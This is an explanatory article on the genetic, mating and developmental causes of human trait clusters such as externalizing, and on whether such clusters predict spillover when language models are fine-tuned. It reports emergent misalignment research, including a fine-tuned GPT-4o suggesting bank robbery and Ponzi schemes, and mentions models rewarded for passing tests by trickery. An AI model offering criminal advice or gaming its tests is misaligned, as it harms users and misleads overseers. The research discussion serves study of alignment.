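# Genetic and Developmental Causes of Human Trait Clusters, and Whether Language Models Should Share Them

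## What it means for traits to go together, and why it matters for language models

Trait covariation is the tendency of two or more traits to rise and fall together across individuals. In people, dishonesty, aggression and impulsiveness tend to occur together, as do many other traits, good and bad. Psychologists, geneticists and biologists have proposed several causes for such clusters, including shared genes, choice of partners, natural selection and upbringing. More recently, the clusters have interested researchers who study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, and training one behavior into a model can unintentionally change others. Knowledge of people would help researchers predict these side effects if human trait clusters carry over into models, but could mislead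 them if the clusters do not.

Antisocial behavior, heavy drinking and impulsiveness form one of the best-documented human trait clusters. *Alcohol Use Disorder and Antisocial and Borderline Personality Disorders* (Helle, Watts and colleagues, 2019) reviews how often clinical forms of these traits occur in the same person. Antisocial personality disorder is the diagnosis for adults who persistently violate the rights of others, deceive, manipulate and act on impulse. Between 1% and 4% of people in community surveys meet its criteria, compared with 19% to 22% of people with alcohol use disorder, the clinical term for problem drinking. About 68% of people with antisocial personality disorder also have alcohol use disorder.

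These figures probably overstate the link. Many come from patients in treatment, who tend to have more than one problem, and the diagnoses overlap, since impulsiveness is part of the definition of antisocial personality disorder. Helle and colleagues give the example of someone who routinely drives drunk. Either a drinking disorder or a general habit of breaking rules could explain this, but interviewers tend to attribute it to alcohol by default. Still, these flaws seem unlikely to fully explain a rate of antisocial personality disorder more than four times the usual one. Psychologists use the term "externalizing" for the wider cluster of antisocial behavior, substance use, impulsiveness and attention problems.

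### Correlations and factors

To study such a cluster, researchers must first turn the traits into numbers. *Cascades From Early Adolescent Impulsivity to Late Adolescent Antisocial Personality Disorder* measured impulsiveness with 13 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you usually do and say things without stopping to think?", and gave each teenager a score from 0 to 13. The table below uses invented scores from 0 to 10 for six people.

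| Person | Rule-breaking | Drinking | Impulsiveness | Piano skill | Average of the first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Carol | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5.7 |
| David | 6 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4.7 |
| Emma | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7.0 |
| Frank | 8 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 7.7 |

A correlation measures how closely two columns move together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). To compute it for rule-breaking and drinking, we multiply each person's distances from the two column averages, which are both 5. Anna is 3 below average on rule-breaking and 2 below on drinking, so she contributes +6. Carol is 1 below on one and 1 above on the other, so she contributes −1. The six products add up to 22. The largest possible total for two columns with this much spread is 28, so the correlation is 22/28,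 or 0.79. Impulsiveness correlates at 0.75 with rule-breaking and at 0.86 with drinking. Piano skill has a correlation of almost exactly zero with all three.

Correlations between real traits are usually much weaker than this, and they allow many exceptions like Carol, who is impulsive but breaks few rules. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one trait that goes along with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.34 corresponds to a share of about 12%.

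The first three columns track each other so closely that a single number can replace them with little loss. The plain average in the last column is a crude version of what psychologists call a factor, a statistical summary of what several correlated measures share. Researchers usually calculate factors with factor analysis, which refines the average by giving more weight to the measures that correlate most strongly with the rest. Real factors combine more varied measures. For example, the externalizing factor in *Genetic associations between orexin genes and phenotypes related to behavioral regulation* combines attention problems, problem drinking, cannabis use, smoking, age at first sex, number of sexual partners and general willingness to take risks.

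A factor need not be a single cause. The same three columns, and so the same factor, could arise because drinking makes people impulsive, because impulsive people take up drinking, or because a rough neighborhood encourages all three traits. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* discusses an example from the psychologist John Richters, a correlation of 0.34 between marital discord and antisocial behavior. Discord may cause the behavior, the behavior may cause the discord, or each may cause the other. Each of these can happen directly or through another variable, which makes six explanations. The seventh is that a third variable causes both. Richters complains that researchers usually assume only one of the seven can be right. One man's marriage may go bad because he brawls, while another man may start brawling because his marriage went bad, and a correlation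 across many couples combines both cases.

A correlation also depends on the population in which it is measured. In a survey of young adults in four countries, *Preliminary validity and reliability evidence of the Brief Antisocial Behavior Scale* found a medium-sized correlation between alcohol use and antisocial behavior in the United States and none in the Netherlands. The result surprised the researchers and needs to be replicated. One possible reason is that drinking is a weaker sign of a person's attitude to rules in places where fewer rules restrict it.

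### How language models acquire traits

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. The model receives the beginning of a document and assigns probabilities to what might come next. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that the actual continuation becomes more probable. Over trillions of predictions, the model learns grammar, facts, and a good deal about people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, a model has to estimate what David wants and what sort of man he is.

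A persona is a character that a language model can represent and act out, with its own pattern of traits. *A case for model persona research*, by researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, loosely defines personas as "collections of correlated propensities", so by this definition a persona is a trait cluster.

After pretraining alone, a model will continue a villain's speech as readily as a doctor's advice. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Most of these are conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant, and the training makes helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, compares this to choosing one character from an enormous cast and putting it center stage. Marks and colleagues, who work there, argue that fine-tuning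 mostly selects and refines a persona that was already available after pretraining. They think each example is evidence about the Assistant's character, so training on it shifts the model toward the sort of person who would give that reply. They are unsure how completely this explains the behavior of AI assistants.

The account would explain emergent misalignment, an otherwise odd finding in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in many other ways. Researchers first reported it in models they had trained to write insecure computer code, and it has since appeared with other training material. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o, then one of the company's main models, after fine-tuning on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user who needed money quickly asked for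 ten ideas, the ordinary GPT-4o began with freelance work and selling valuables, while the fine-tuned version began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Car maintenance has no obvious connection to these crimes, but a person who knowingly gives dangerous advice about brakes may well be unscrupulous in other ways.

### The hope, the worry and the objection

Good traits go together in people, at least to some degree, and models learn from human text that contains this pattern. By the same reasoning, training some good traits into a model may produce others, including ones that nobody trained directly. That would be valuable, because developers cannot write an example for every situation a model will meet, and some traits are hard to train. Teaching a model never to cheat on its tasks, for instance, seems to require tasks on which cheating is impossible.

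Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) acted on this hope at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They used reinforcement learning, a form of fine-tuning that strengthens a model's own high-scoring answers, and included a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 other tests. Several of those tests, such as the ones for deception, measure something close to the honesty that the researchers had rewarded, so the count includes both rewarded traits in new settings and traits they had not rewarded. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) calls broad good behavior after narrow training of this kind "emergent alignment".

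Bad traits may go together in the same way. If a developer overlooks some wrong answers in a training set, or rewards a model for passing tests by trickery, the model may learn other bad traits besides carelessness or trickery. Good traits can also go together with bad ones. If the confident people in books and on web forums are often arrogant, training a model to be confident could also make it arrogant.

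Some skeptics accept the experiments but doubt that they matter much in the long run. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the link between good behaviors a minor piece of good news. It argues that what a model has learned to treat as "good" may only resemble goodness, for example by giving too much weight to social consensus, and that a model that can play a good character may still have other drives. Both doubts concern future systems far more capable than people, and they leave open whether traits go together in current models.

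Another objection is to the inference from people to models, and it starts from the causes of human trait clusters. The same genetic variant can influence more than one trait. If impulsive people often have children with heavy drinkers, the children can inherit both tendencies even where no single gene affects both. Natural selection may favor combinations of traits, such as early reproduction and a taste for risk. In animals, selection on one behavior may change others that depend on the same hormones or growth process. Selection may also have shaped honesty, fairness and kindness as a single disposition, or as several separate ones. An early trait can change a child's circumstances, which then change other traits. Deprivation or care may affect more traits at one stage of childhood than at another.

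A language model has no genes, mate or childhood. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that this matters for honesty. Natural selection had to build human brains from a genome too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is useful, and genes that made people care about honesty were a simpler way to make them look trustworthy. Training adjusts a model's billions of parameters directly, without that bottleneck. On this view, human honesty and friendship depend too much on how evolution works for us to expect them from a different process. But a model could still learn the pattern of human traits from text without sharing the causes of that pattern.

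### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments on this subject often slide between three statements about a trait A and a trait B:

1. People who are high in A tend to be high in B.
2. Raising A in one person raises B in that person.
3. Training A into a model raises B in that model.

A survey can establish the statement about people in general. Establishing the statement about one person requires an experiment, or at least repeated measurements of the same people over time. Establishing the statement about models requires training a model and measuring B before and after. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting change in B spillover.

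Typing shows how much the three can differ. The methodologist Ellen Hamaker uses this example in a 2012 book chapter, which *Individuals are not small groups, II* (2019) discusses at length. Across people, fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones, because practice improves both speed and accuracy. A beginner might type 40 words a minute and get six in every hundred wrong, while an experienced secretary types 80 and gets two wrong. But if the secretary tries to type at 100, she will make more errors. Speed and accuracy rise together across the population, but each typist becomes less accurate when she speeds up. Someone who relied on the population pattern would advise the secretary to type faster to reduce her errors, and she would make more. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. In *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (2013), Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues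 argue that it is more common than psychologists think, and most likely when someone draws conclusions about individuals from data about populations.

Neither fact about typists is enough to predict what a language model would do. Human text comes both from professionals who are proud of their typing speed and write spotless prose, and from people who apologize for their typos because they are writing in a hurry. A model fine-tuned on messages whose authors mention how fast they are typing might make fewer errors or more, depending on which of these writers the messages resemble. To find out, we would have to train the model and count its errors.

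For drinking and impulsiveness, whether the second statement follows from the first depends on what causes the cluster. Helle and colleagues describe several possible models. In one, heavy drinking "scars" the personality and makes a person more impulsive, so a drinker who stopped might become calmer. In another, impulsiveness comes first and causes problems that lead to drinking, so stopping would do little to change it. Few studies compare the models directly, though the existing evidence tends to favor impulsiveness coming first. In a third model, both problems have a common cause, so treating one might not help the other. Genes are an obvious candidate for that cause, and twin studies are one way to look for their influence.

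## Twin and genetic studies of antisocial behavior, addiction and mental disorder

Identical twins have essentially the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time. So if identical twins are more alike in their drinking than fraternal twins are, the most likely reason is their genes.

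Researchers compare identical and fraternal twins to estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. The simplest estimate is twice the gap between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations. If drinking correlates at 0.50 in identical pairs and 0.25 in fraternal pairs, its estimated heritability is 2 × (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.50. Researchers double the gap because fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people, so the gap reflects only the other half.

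A heritability of 0.50 for drinking does not mean that half of a person's drinking comes from their genes, or that drinking is hard to change. If every bar and shop stopped selling alcohol, people would drink less, whatever the heritability.

### Why two traits go together

The same logic works for a pair of traits, if we compare one twin's level of the first trait with the other twin's level of the second. Suppose that drinking and impulsiveness correlate at 0.40 within the same person. One twin's drinking correlates with the other twin's impulsiveness at 0.36 in identical pairs and at 0.18 in fraternal pairs. We can split the 0.40 into a part due to genes (G), a part due to surroundings that both twins share, such as their parents' income (C), and a part due to experiences that only one twin has, such as a head injury (E). Then:

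- within one person, G + C + E = 0.40
- across identical twins, G + C = 0.36
- across fraternal twins, ½G + C = 0.18

Subtracting the last line from the one above it leaves ½G = 0.18, so G = 2 × (0.36 − 0.18) = 0.36. Genes therefore account for 0.36/0.40, or 90%, of the covariation. Shared surroundings contribute nothing in this example, and separate experiences contribute the remaining 0.04.

The genetic correlation measures how strongly the genetic influences on one trait correlate with those on another, from −1 to 1. It equals G divided by the square root of the product of the two heritabilities. If both heritabilities are 0.5, the genetic correlation is 0.36/0.5 = 0.72. So genes can explain nearly all of the link between two traits even though each trait also has genetic influences of its own. Conversely, two traits with heritabilities of only 0.1 could have a genetic correlation of 1,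 but shared genes would add just 0.1 to the correlation between them.

These estimates depend on several assumptions. The most disputed is the equal environments assumption, which is that identical twins' surroundings are no more similar than fraternal twins' in ways that affect the traits. Wearing matching clothes probably doesn't affect the traits, but going to the same parties might. Even small violations matter because the formula doubles them. Suppose that going to the same parties adds 0.04 to the figure for identical twins, which would otherwise be 0.32. G then falls to 2 × (0.32 − 0.18) = 0.28, and the genetic share of the covariation drops from 90% to 70%.

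The method also assumes that the effects of different genes add up, and that parents do not choose partners who resemble them. It counts any effect that genes have through the environment as genetic. If teachers are harsh with impulsive children and the harshness drives some of them to drink, identical twins will tend to share both the impulsiveness and the harsh treatment. The method then counts the link between impulsiveness and drinking as genetic, even though kinder treatment from teachers could prevent it.

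### Externalizing in twins

Krueger and colleagues applied the method to the externalizing cluster in *Etiologic connections among substance dependence, antisocial behavior, and personality* (2002). They assessed 1,048 seventeen-year-old twins in Minnesota for alcohol dependence, drug dependence, conduct disorder (a diagnosis for young people who persistently break rules or hurt others), other antisocial behavior, and an unrestrained personality. One factor linked all five measures and was 81% heritable. Each measure also had its own influences. *Examining associations between genetic and neural risk for externalizing behaviors in adolescence* cites similar estimates, from 81% to 84%.

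The separate disorders are less heritable than the factor. *Multivariate genetic analyses of 2.2 million individuals reveal broad and substance-specific pathways* (Poore, Chatzinakos and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of about 40% to 60% for substance use disorders. Measurement error explains part of the difference. A teenager who misremembers how much he drank adds noise to the drinking measure, but that noise mostly drops out of the factor, which keeps only what the measures have in common. The 81% is therefore the heritability of this common part, not of crime or addiction.

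Twin studies also indicate that most of the genetic risk for addiction is shared across substances. According to Poore and colleagues, these shared influences make up 74% to 80% of the genetic influences on alcohol use disorder and 62% to 74% of those on other substance use disorders.

### How researchers get a factor from genomes

Twin studies can show that genes influence a trait, but not which genes. To find specific genetic variants, researchers use genome-wide association studies. At millions of places where people commonly differ by a single letter of DNA, they test whether people with one version have slightly more of the trait. The results give each variant's estimated effect, which is almost always tiny, and its z-score, which is the effect divided by its standard error.

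To estimate a genetic correlation, researchers compare the tables for two traits. The usual method relies on the fact that people inherit DNA in blocks, so neighboring variants tend to travel together. A variant with many such companions also picks up their effects. Its linkage disequilibrium score, or LD score, measures how much companionship it has. If many variants influence both drinking and smoking in the same direction, variants with high LD scores will tend to have large z-scores of the same sign for both traits. The product of the two z-scores then rises with the LD score:

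average of z₁ × z₂ = (√(N₁N₂) × G / M) × LD score + constant

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of people in the two studies, M is the number of variants, and G is again the genetic part of the covariation, but now only the part that common variants capture. G can be calculated from the slope of the line. People who took part in both studies raise all the products by about the same amount whatever the LD score, so they change the constant but not the slope. Applying the method to one trait at a time gives each trait's heritability. As with twins, the genetic correlation is G divided by the square root of the product of the two heritabilities.

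The two tables can come from studies of entirely different people, which *The next 10 years of behavioural genomic research* describes as a great advantage. Researchers can estimate the genetic correlation between schizophrenia and cannabis use without assessing anyone for both.

Researchers who have a genetic correlation for every pair of traits can look for factors in those correlations, as others do with questionnaire scores. This technique is called genomic structural equation modeling. Each trait gets a loading, which measures how strongly it is related to the factor. If a single factor explains everything two traits share, their genetic correlation should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a genetic correlation of 0.56. A computer searches for the loadings that best fit all the correlations at once, and the researchers compare models with different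 numbers of factors.

Two statistics describe how well a model fits. The SRMR is roughly the typical gap between the observed correlations and those the model predicts, so lower is better. The CFI compares the model with one in which all the traits are unrelated, and a perfect score is 1. Davis, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating HiTOP and RDoC frameworks Part I*, use the common thresholds of a CFI above 0.90 and an SRMR below 0.08.

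### The externalizing genome studies

Karlsson Linnér and colleagues (2021), in *Multivariate analysis of 1.5 million people identifies genetic associations with traits*, applied this approach to the seven traits in the externalizing factor described earlier, including attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), smoking and willingness to take risks. A single factor fit the traits well, with a CFI of 0.96 and an SRMR of 0.08. More than 500 regions of the genome were associated with this factor, and they contained a disproportionate number of genes active in the brain and in nervous system development.

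Sample sizes differed greatly between the traits within the total of 1.5 million people. The smoking data covered 1,251,809 people and the ADHD data only 53,293, according to *Genes regulating levels of ω‐3 long‐chain polyunsaturated fatty acids*. The seven traits do not include antisocial behavior, which is central to the usual idea of externalizing. The study used only traits with data on more than 50,000 people, and the genetic data on antisocial behavior that Davis and colleagues later used covered 16,400.

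Still, there is good evidence that antisocial behavior belongs with the rest. Karlsson Linnér and colleagues built a polygenic score, which adds up the genetic variants a person carries, each weighted by its estimated effect. The score predicted criminal convictions, opioid use disorder, suicide, HIV infection and unemployment, none of which had been included in the analysis. Genes affect some of these outcomes only indirectly. For example, a person can lose a job because of a conviction, and the score would then predict unemployment too.

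Later studies have included more people and traits. In *Advancing Genomic Understanding of Externalizing Psychopathology via a Multi-Ancestry GWAS*, Mallard describes an analysis of more than 3 million people that found over 1,400 associated regions of the genome. The resulting polygenic score explains 12% of the variation in externalizing, about 30% more than the original score. This is high for a prediction from DNA alone, but far below the 81% estimated from twins. The score falls short partly because it relies on noisy estimates of very many small effects and misses most rare variants, and the twin estimate may also be too high.

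Poore and colleagues analyzed ten traits, including separate disorders for alcohol, tobacco, cannabis and opioids, in 2.2 million people of European ancestry. They compared a model with a single externalizing factor to a model with two factors, one for addiction and one for general lack of restraint. Both models fit, and the two factors in the second model correlated at 0.87, so most of the genetic risk for addiction seems to also be risk for a wider lack of restraint. After removing the shared risk, they found that the remaining risk for problem drinking involved genes for enzymes that break down alcohol, and the remaining risk for problem tobacco use involved genes for the receptors on which nicotine acts.

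### Fourteen psychiatric disorders

*Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders* (Grotzinger et al., 2025) extended the approach to mental disorders in general, with data on 1,056,201 cases. Most of the analysis was again limited to people of European ancestry. The best model had five correlated factors, with a CFI of 0.97 and an SRMR of 0.06.

| Factor | Disorders that mainly define it | Weaker members |
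|---|---|---|
| Compulsive | Anorexia nervosa, obsessive-compulsive disorder | Tourette's syndrome, anxiety |
| Schizophrenia and bipolar | Schizophrenia, bipolar disorder | |
| Neurodevelopmental | Autism, ADHD | Tourette's syndrome |
| Internalizing | Depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder | |
| Substance use | Opioid, cannabis and alcohol use disorders, nicotine dependence | ADHD |

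On average, the factors explained about 66% of the genetic variation in each disorder, but they explained only 13% in Tourette's syndrome. The internalizing and substance use factors were the most strongly correlated, at 0.60, so the genetic risk for addiction overlaps considerably with the genetic risk for depression and anxiety.

How traits group into factors depends heavily on which traits researchers include, and the groupings can change even if the underlying correlations do not. For example, in an analysis with smoking, drinking and risk-taking, ADHD grouped with them as an externalizing trait. In an analysis that included autism but not risk-taking, ADHD grouped mainly with autism. The neurodevelopmental factor also had a genetic correlation of 0.94 with childhood aggression, so a researcher who started from aggression might draw yet another cluster.

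### Is there one general factor of mental disorder?

Almost all of the genetic correlations between mental disorders are positive, which has led some psychologists to propose a general factor of psychopathology, or p factor. It resembles general intelligence, the factor psychologists use to summarize the positive correlations between mental tests. People with a high p factor are at greater risk of many disorders.

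Liu, Lichtenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the genetic etiology across the continuum of the general psychopathology factor*, analyzed ten diagnoses in Swedish health registers. All ten loaded positively on a general factor, from 0.35 for eating disorders to 0.68 for depression and drug misuse. They then counted each person's diagnoses in 580,891 pairs of siblings, as a proxy for the factor. The more diagnoses the older sibling had, the more the younger sibling had on average, even at very high counts.

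Mild intellectual disability runs in families, but severe cases often result from a rare mutation or an injury that affects only one child, so that child's siblings are mostly unaffected. The line for the Swedish siblings did not flatten or turn down at the top, as we would expect if the worst cases of mental disorder had such causes. In 17,170 pairs of twins, the heritability of the count was 0.41, and the estimates for people with extreme counts were 0.42 to 0.45. This suggests that many common variants influence a person's overall burden of disorder, whether mild or severe.

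This does not show that the burden has one cause. The Swedish model fit almost perfectly, with a CFI of 0.999, but the researchers fitted three factors and then rotated them into a general factor and three narrower ones. Rotation describes the same correlations differently without changing the fit, so the fit is not evidence for the general factor in particular.

A general factor can appear without a general cause. For example, one set of genes might influence depression and drinking, another drinking and ADHD, and a third depression and ADHD. If the sets are independent, have equal effects and are the only influences, each pair of conditions will correlate at 0.5. A single factor with a loading of 0.71 on each condition fits these correlations perfectly, even though no gene affects all three. With more conditions, a researcher could rule out some such arrangements, but many others would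 still be possible.

A single factor usually fits real genetic data worse than several factors do. *Isolating transdiagnostic effects reveals specific genetic profiles in psychiatric disorders* found an average genetic correlation of 0.29 among 11 disorders, but a one-factor model fit poorly. Davis and colleagues needed two factors, correlated at 0.37, to model 16 externalizing and internalizing traits, including milder ones such as irritability and loneliness.

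| Study | Traits | Model | CFI | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsson Linnér and colleagues | 7 externalizing traits | One factor | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Grotzinger and colleagues | 14 disorders | Five correlated factors | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Grotzinger and colleagues | 14 disorders | Five factors under a general factor | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Davis and colleagues | 16 traits | Two correlated factors | 0.91 | 0.09 |
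| Davis and colleagues | 16 traits | One factor | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| *Isolating transdiagnostic effects reveals specific genetic profiles in psychiatric disorders* | 11 disorders | One factor | 0.82 | 0.12 |

A general factor fits the data better when it sits above narrower ones, as in the second model from Grotzinger and colleagues. There, the internalizing factor loaded at 0.95 on the general factor, while the other four loaded at 0.50 to 0.63, so the general factor in these data is close to a factor for depression and anxiety. The researchers also found 117 regions of the genome whose effects differed too much between the five factors to fit the general one, compared with 33 that did not fit the five-factor model.

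Pettersson (2025), in *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor*, defends the p factor against several critics. Watts and colleagues had reported that its loadings ranged from 0.17 to 0.87 across studies of children, and that in one sample, removing a single scale could change the factor drastically. Pettersson found that the eight lowest loadings all came from one Dutch dataset, most of them from teachers' ratings of six-year-olds. When he repeated this removal in ten other datasets, the pattern of loadings hardly changed. This is a fairly convincing reply to the charge that the factor is unstable.

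Fried and colleagues object that the factor adds little to a simple count of diagnoses, because the two correlated at 0.99 in one wave of their data and 0.87 in another. Pettersson replies that a reliable measure should show a high correlation, and that Fried and colleagues' method overstated it. But another of his results seems to support the critics. When he reversed the order of the loadings, so that the diagnoses that had counted most now counted least, people's new scores still correlated at 0.87 on average with their original scores. So the ranking of people is robust, but largely because almost any weighted count of problems gives a similar ranking.

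The genetic dispute is about a test that checks whether a variant acts through the general factor. An earlier study by Grotzinger's group used a model with a general factor above narrower ones, found only two variants that passed the test, and concluded that a single dimension of genetic risk was of little use. Pettersson simulated variants that influenced both the general factor and a narrower one, and the test wrongly rejected the general factor about 98% of the time. The new study of 14 disorders found 160 regions associated with the general factor, so the earlier result was probably too pessimistic. Pettersson argues only that a genetic basis for the general factor is possible, and warns that correlations alone rarely reveal the process behind them.

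### Does one trait change the other?

Measuring the same twins repeatedly helps to show whether one trait in a cluster changes another or both merely have causes in common.

Waaktaar, Skaug and Torgersen (2025), in *The etiological relationship between the general factors of psychopathology and personality*, followed 1,538 pairs of Norwegian twins with three questionnaires between the ages of 12 and 22. They combined seven kinds of symptoms, from anxiety to delinquency and substance abuse, into one factor, and five broad personality traits, such as emotional stability and conscientiousness, into another. Their statistical model separates a person's usual level on each factor from temporary departures from it. For example, if a girl has more symptoms than usual at 15, the model tests whether her personality score at 17 also differs from her usual score.

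Changes in symptoms did not predict later changes in personality to any important degree, or vice versa. The symptom and personality factors were both fairly stable, mostly for genetic reasons, and about a quarter of the genetic influence on their stability was shared. So personality and mental disorder are linked in this age group partly because some of the same genes affect both.

The study could have missed brief or narrow effects. The questionnaires were about two years apart, so a bad month could have changed a teenager's personality temporarily without the change being recorded. Combining seven kinds of symptoms could also hide a link between just two traits, such as an effect of heavy drinking on impulsiveness. Also, fewer than a third of the invited pairs answered the first questionnaire, and even fewer answered the last.

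### Direct and indirect effects of a gene

Pleiotropy, the influence of one genetic variant on more than one trait, is extremely common but does not by itself make traits correlate. Davis and colleagues estimated that about 95% of the variants that influence externalizing or internalizing problems influence both, yet the genetic correlation was only 0.37. About 63% of the shared variants affect both kinds of problem in the same direction. The other 37% raise one while lowering the other, which cancels much of the correlation the first group would produce.

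A genetic variant can affect two traits directly, which geneticists call horizontal pleiotropy. For example, a variant that alters brain development might make a child both inattentive and fond of risk. In vertical pleiotropy, the variant affects one trait, which then affects the other. A variant that makes alcohol unpleasant might reduce fighting only because its carriers are seldom drunk. Both kinds produce a genetic correlation, and the methods described so far cannot distinguish them. The difference matters for treatment. If drinking causes the fights, keeping people sober will prevent them, but a drug that improves a child's attention may not reduce the child's fondness for risk.

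Comparing many variants can help separate the two. Suppose each extra unit of drinking causes 0.3 extra units of fighting. A variant that raises drinking by 0.10 units should then raise fighting by 0.03, and one that raises drinking by 0.05 should raise fighting by 0.015. Every variant that affects drinking should show the same ratio, whatever its biological role. If variants that affect drinking by changing how the body breaks down alcohol have no effect on fighting, while those that act in the brain do, drinking probably doesn't explain the link.

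The addictions show a hint of this second pattern. Grotzinger and colleagues found that variants in the genes for breaking down alcohol and for nicotine receptors did not fit the shared substance use factor, because their effects were too specific to one substance. If alcohol problems were the main cause of the other addictions, the alcohol variants should have raised the risk of all of them in proportion. More likely, much of the externalizing cluster comes from many variants with small effects on restraint, which can lead to drinking in one person and to smoking or crime in another. The number of these variants is harder to estimate, because a genetic correlation can also arise without pleiotropy if people high in one trait tend to have children with people high in the other.

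## How the choice of partners can create genetic correlations

In cross-trait assortative mating, one partner's level of one trait correlates with the other partner's level of a different trait. For example, *The Genetic Correlation between Height and IQ* (Keller et al., 2013) found that in 2,936 families, people with high IQs tended to have tall partners, with a correlation of 0.18 for women's IQs and 0.11 for men's. The children of these couples tend to inherit variants for height from one parent and variants for intelligence from the other. Across the population, the two kinds of variant therefore end up in the same people more often than they would by chance, even if no variant affects both traits.

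The same could happen with drinking and impulsiveness if heavy drinkers and impulsive people meet at the same parties, or if cautious people turn both down.

### The arithmetic over several generations

Suppose that drinking and impulsiveness each have a heritability of 0.5 and depend on separate genes, which children inherit independently. The traits start out uncorrelated. People then begin to choose partners in a way that makes each person's drinking correlate at 0.2 with their partner's impulsiveness, with no matching on the same trait.

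A person's genetic value for a trait is the combined effect of all their variants on it. It correlates with the trait at the square root of the heritability, which is about 0.71 for the heritability of 0.5 used here. Her genes for drinking are linked to his genes for impulsiveness through her drinking and his impulsiveness, which correlate at 0.2, so the two genetic values correlate at 0.71 × 0.2 × 0.71 ≈ 0.1.

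A child inherits half of each parent's genetic value on average, but chance affects which variants are passed on. Its effects on the drinking and impulsiveness variants are independent, so it doesn't contribute to the genetic correlation between the two traits. The child's genetic correlation is therefore a quarter of the sum of four correlations: 0.1 between the mother's drinking genes and the father's impulsiveness genes, 0.1 between the father's drinking genes and the mother's impulsiveness genes, and the existing correlation r within each parent.

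new correlation = ¼ × (0.1 + 0.1 + r + r) = ½ × (0.1 + r)

Since r starts at zero, the next generations have these genetic correlations:

- children: ½ × (0.1 + 0) = 0.05
- grandchildren: ½ × (0.1 + 0.05) = 0.075
- great-grandchildren: ½ × (0.1 + 0.075) = 0.0875

The remaining gap halves each generation, so the correlation levels off at roughly 0.1. If people went back to choosing partners at random, the correlation would halve every generation and soon disappear, whereas one due to pleiotropy would remain.

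Comparing siblings can help tell the two apart. In this example, a boy who inherits more drinking variants than his brother is no more likely to have inherited more impulsiveness variants. His drinking genes correlate just as strongly with his brother's impulsiveness genes as with his own. The cross-trait correlation would therefore be as strong between fraternal twins as between identical twins, and a twin study would attribute it to shared surroundings. The externalizing factor in the Minnesota twins was highly heritable, so mate choice probably does not fully explain that cluster. Twin data are not conclusive, however. Keller and colleagues warn that interactions between the two copies of a gene, which make fraternal twins less alike, can hide the effects of mate choice.

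### How much real mating patterns could explain

*Cross-trait assortative mating is widespread and inflates genetic correlation estimates* (Border, Athanasiadis and colleagues, 2022) compared partner correlations with genetic correlations for many pairs of traits. The data covered 20 traits in 40,697 couples from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and six psychiatric diagnoses in 373,283 Danish couples. Partner correlations accounted for 74% of the variation in the genetic correlations, and for 68% after excluding pairs of traits with genetic correlations of 0.30 or more.

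This does not mean that mate choice produced 74% of the genetic correlations, because genetic correlations can also cause correlations between partners' traits. If the same genes affect weight and hip size, and people choose partners of similar weight, then one partner's weight will correlate with the other's hip size. Border and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea, in which people match on only one trait of each pair, and it fit the data poorly.

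They then simulated mating between people whose two traits had unrelated genetic influences. Both traits had a heritability of 0.5, and the partner correlations were all 0.5, both within and between traits. After one generation, the true correlation between the genetic values was 0.11, close to the 0.125 that the formula above gives without same-trait matching. But LD score regression, the usual method of estimating genetic correlations, gave an estimate of 0.21. After three generations, the true correlation was 0.24 and the estimate was 0.44.

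The estimates are about twice as high as they should be because the method counts the same link in both directions. People with many variants that increase drinking now also have more variants that increase impulsiveness than average. In a genome-wide study of impulsiveness, the drinking variants will therefore seem to make people slightly more impulsive. The reverse will happen in a study of drinking, and both errors will look like pleiotropy.

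To apply this to real traits, Border and colleagues gave each trait a separate set of variants and ran the simulation with real heritabilities and partner correlations. For the UK Biobank traits, mate choice alone produced about a quarter of the observed genetic correlation on average. For the psychiatric disorders, it produced 29% after five generations, but the share varied greatly between pairs of disorders. The share rose when the researchers assumed that doctors sometimes mistake one disorder for the other.

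| Pair of disorders | Generations of mating | Misdiagnosis | Share of the genetic correlation reproduced | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD and depression | 3 | 5% | 97% | 73% to 122% |
| Alcohol use disorder and schizophrenia | 5 | None | 83% | 59% to 124% |
| Bipolar disorder and depression | 5 | 15% | 37% | 12% to 62% |
| Anxiety and depression | 5 | None | 21% | 17% to 25% |

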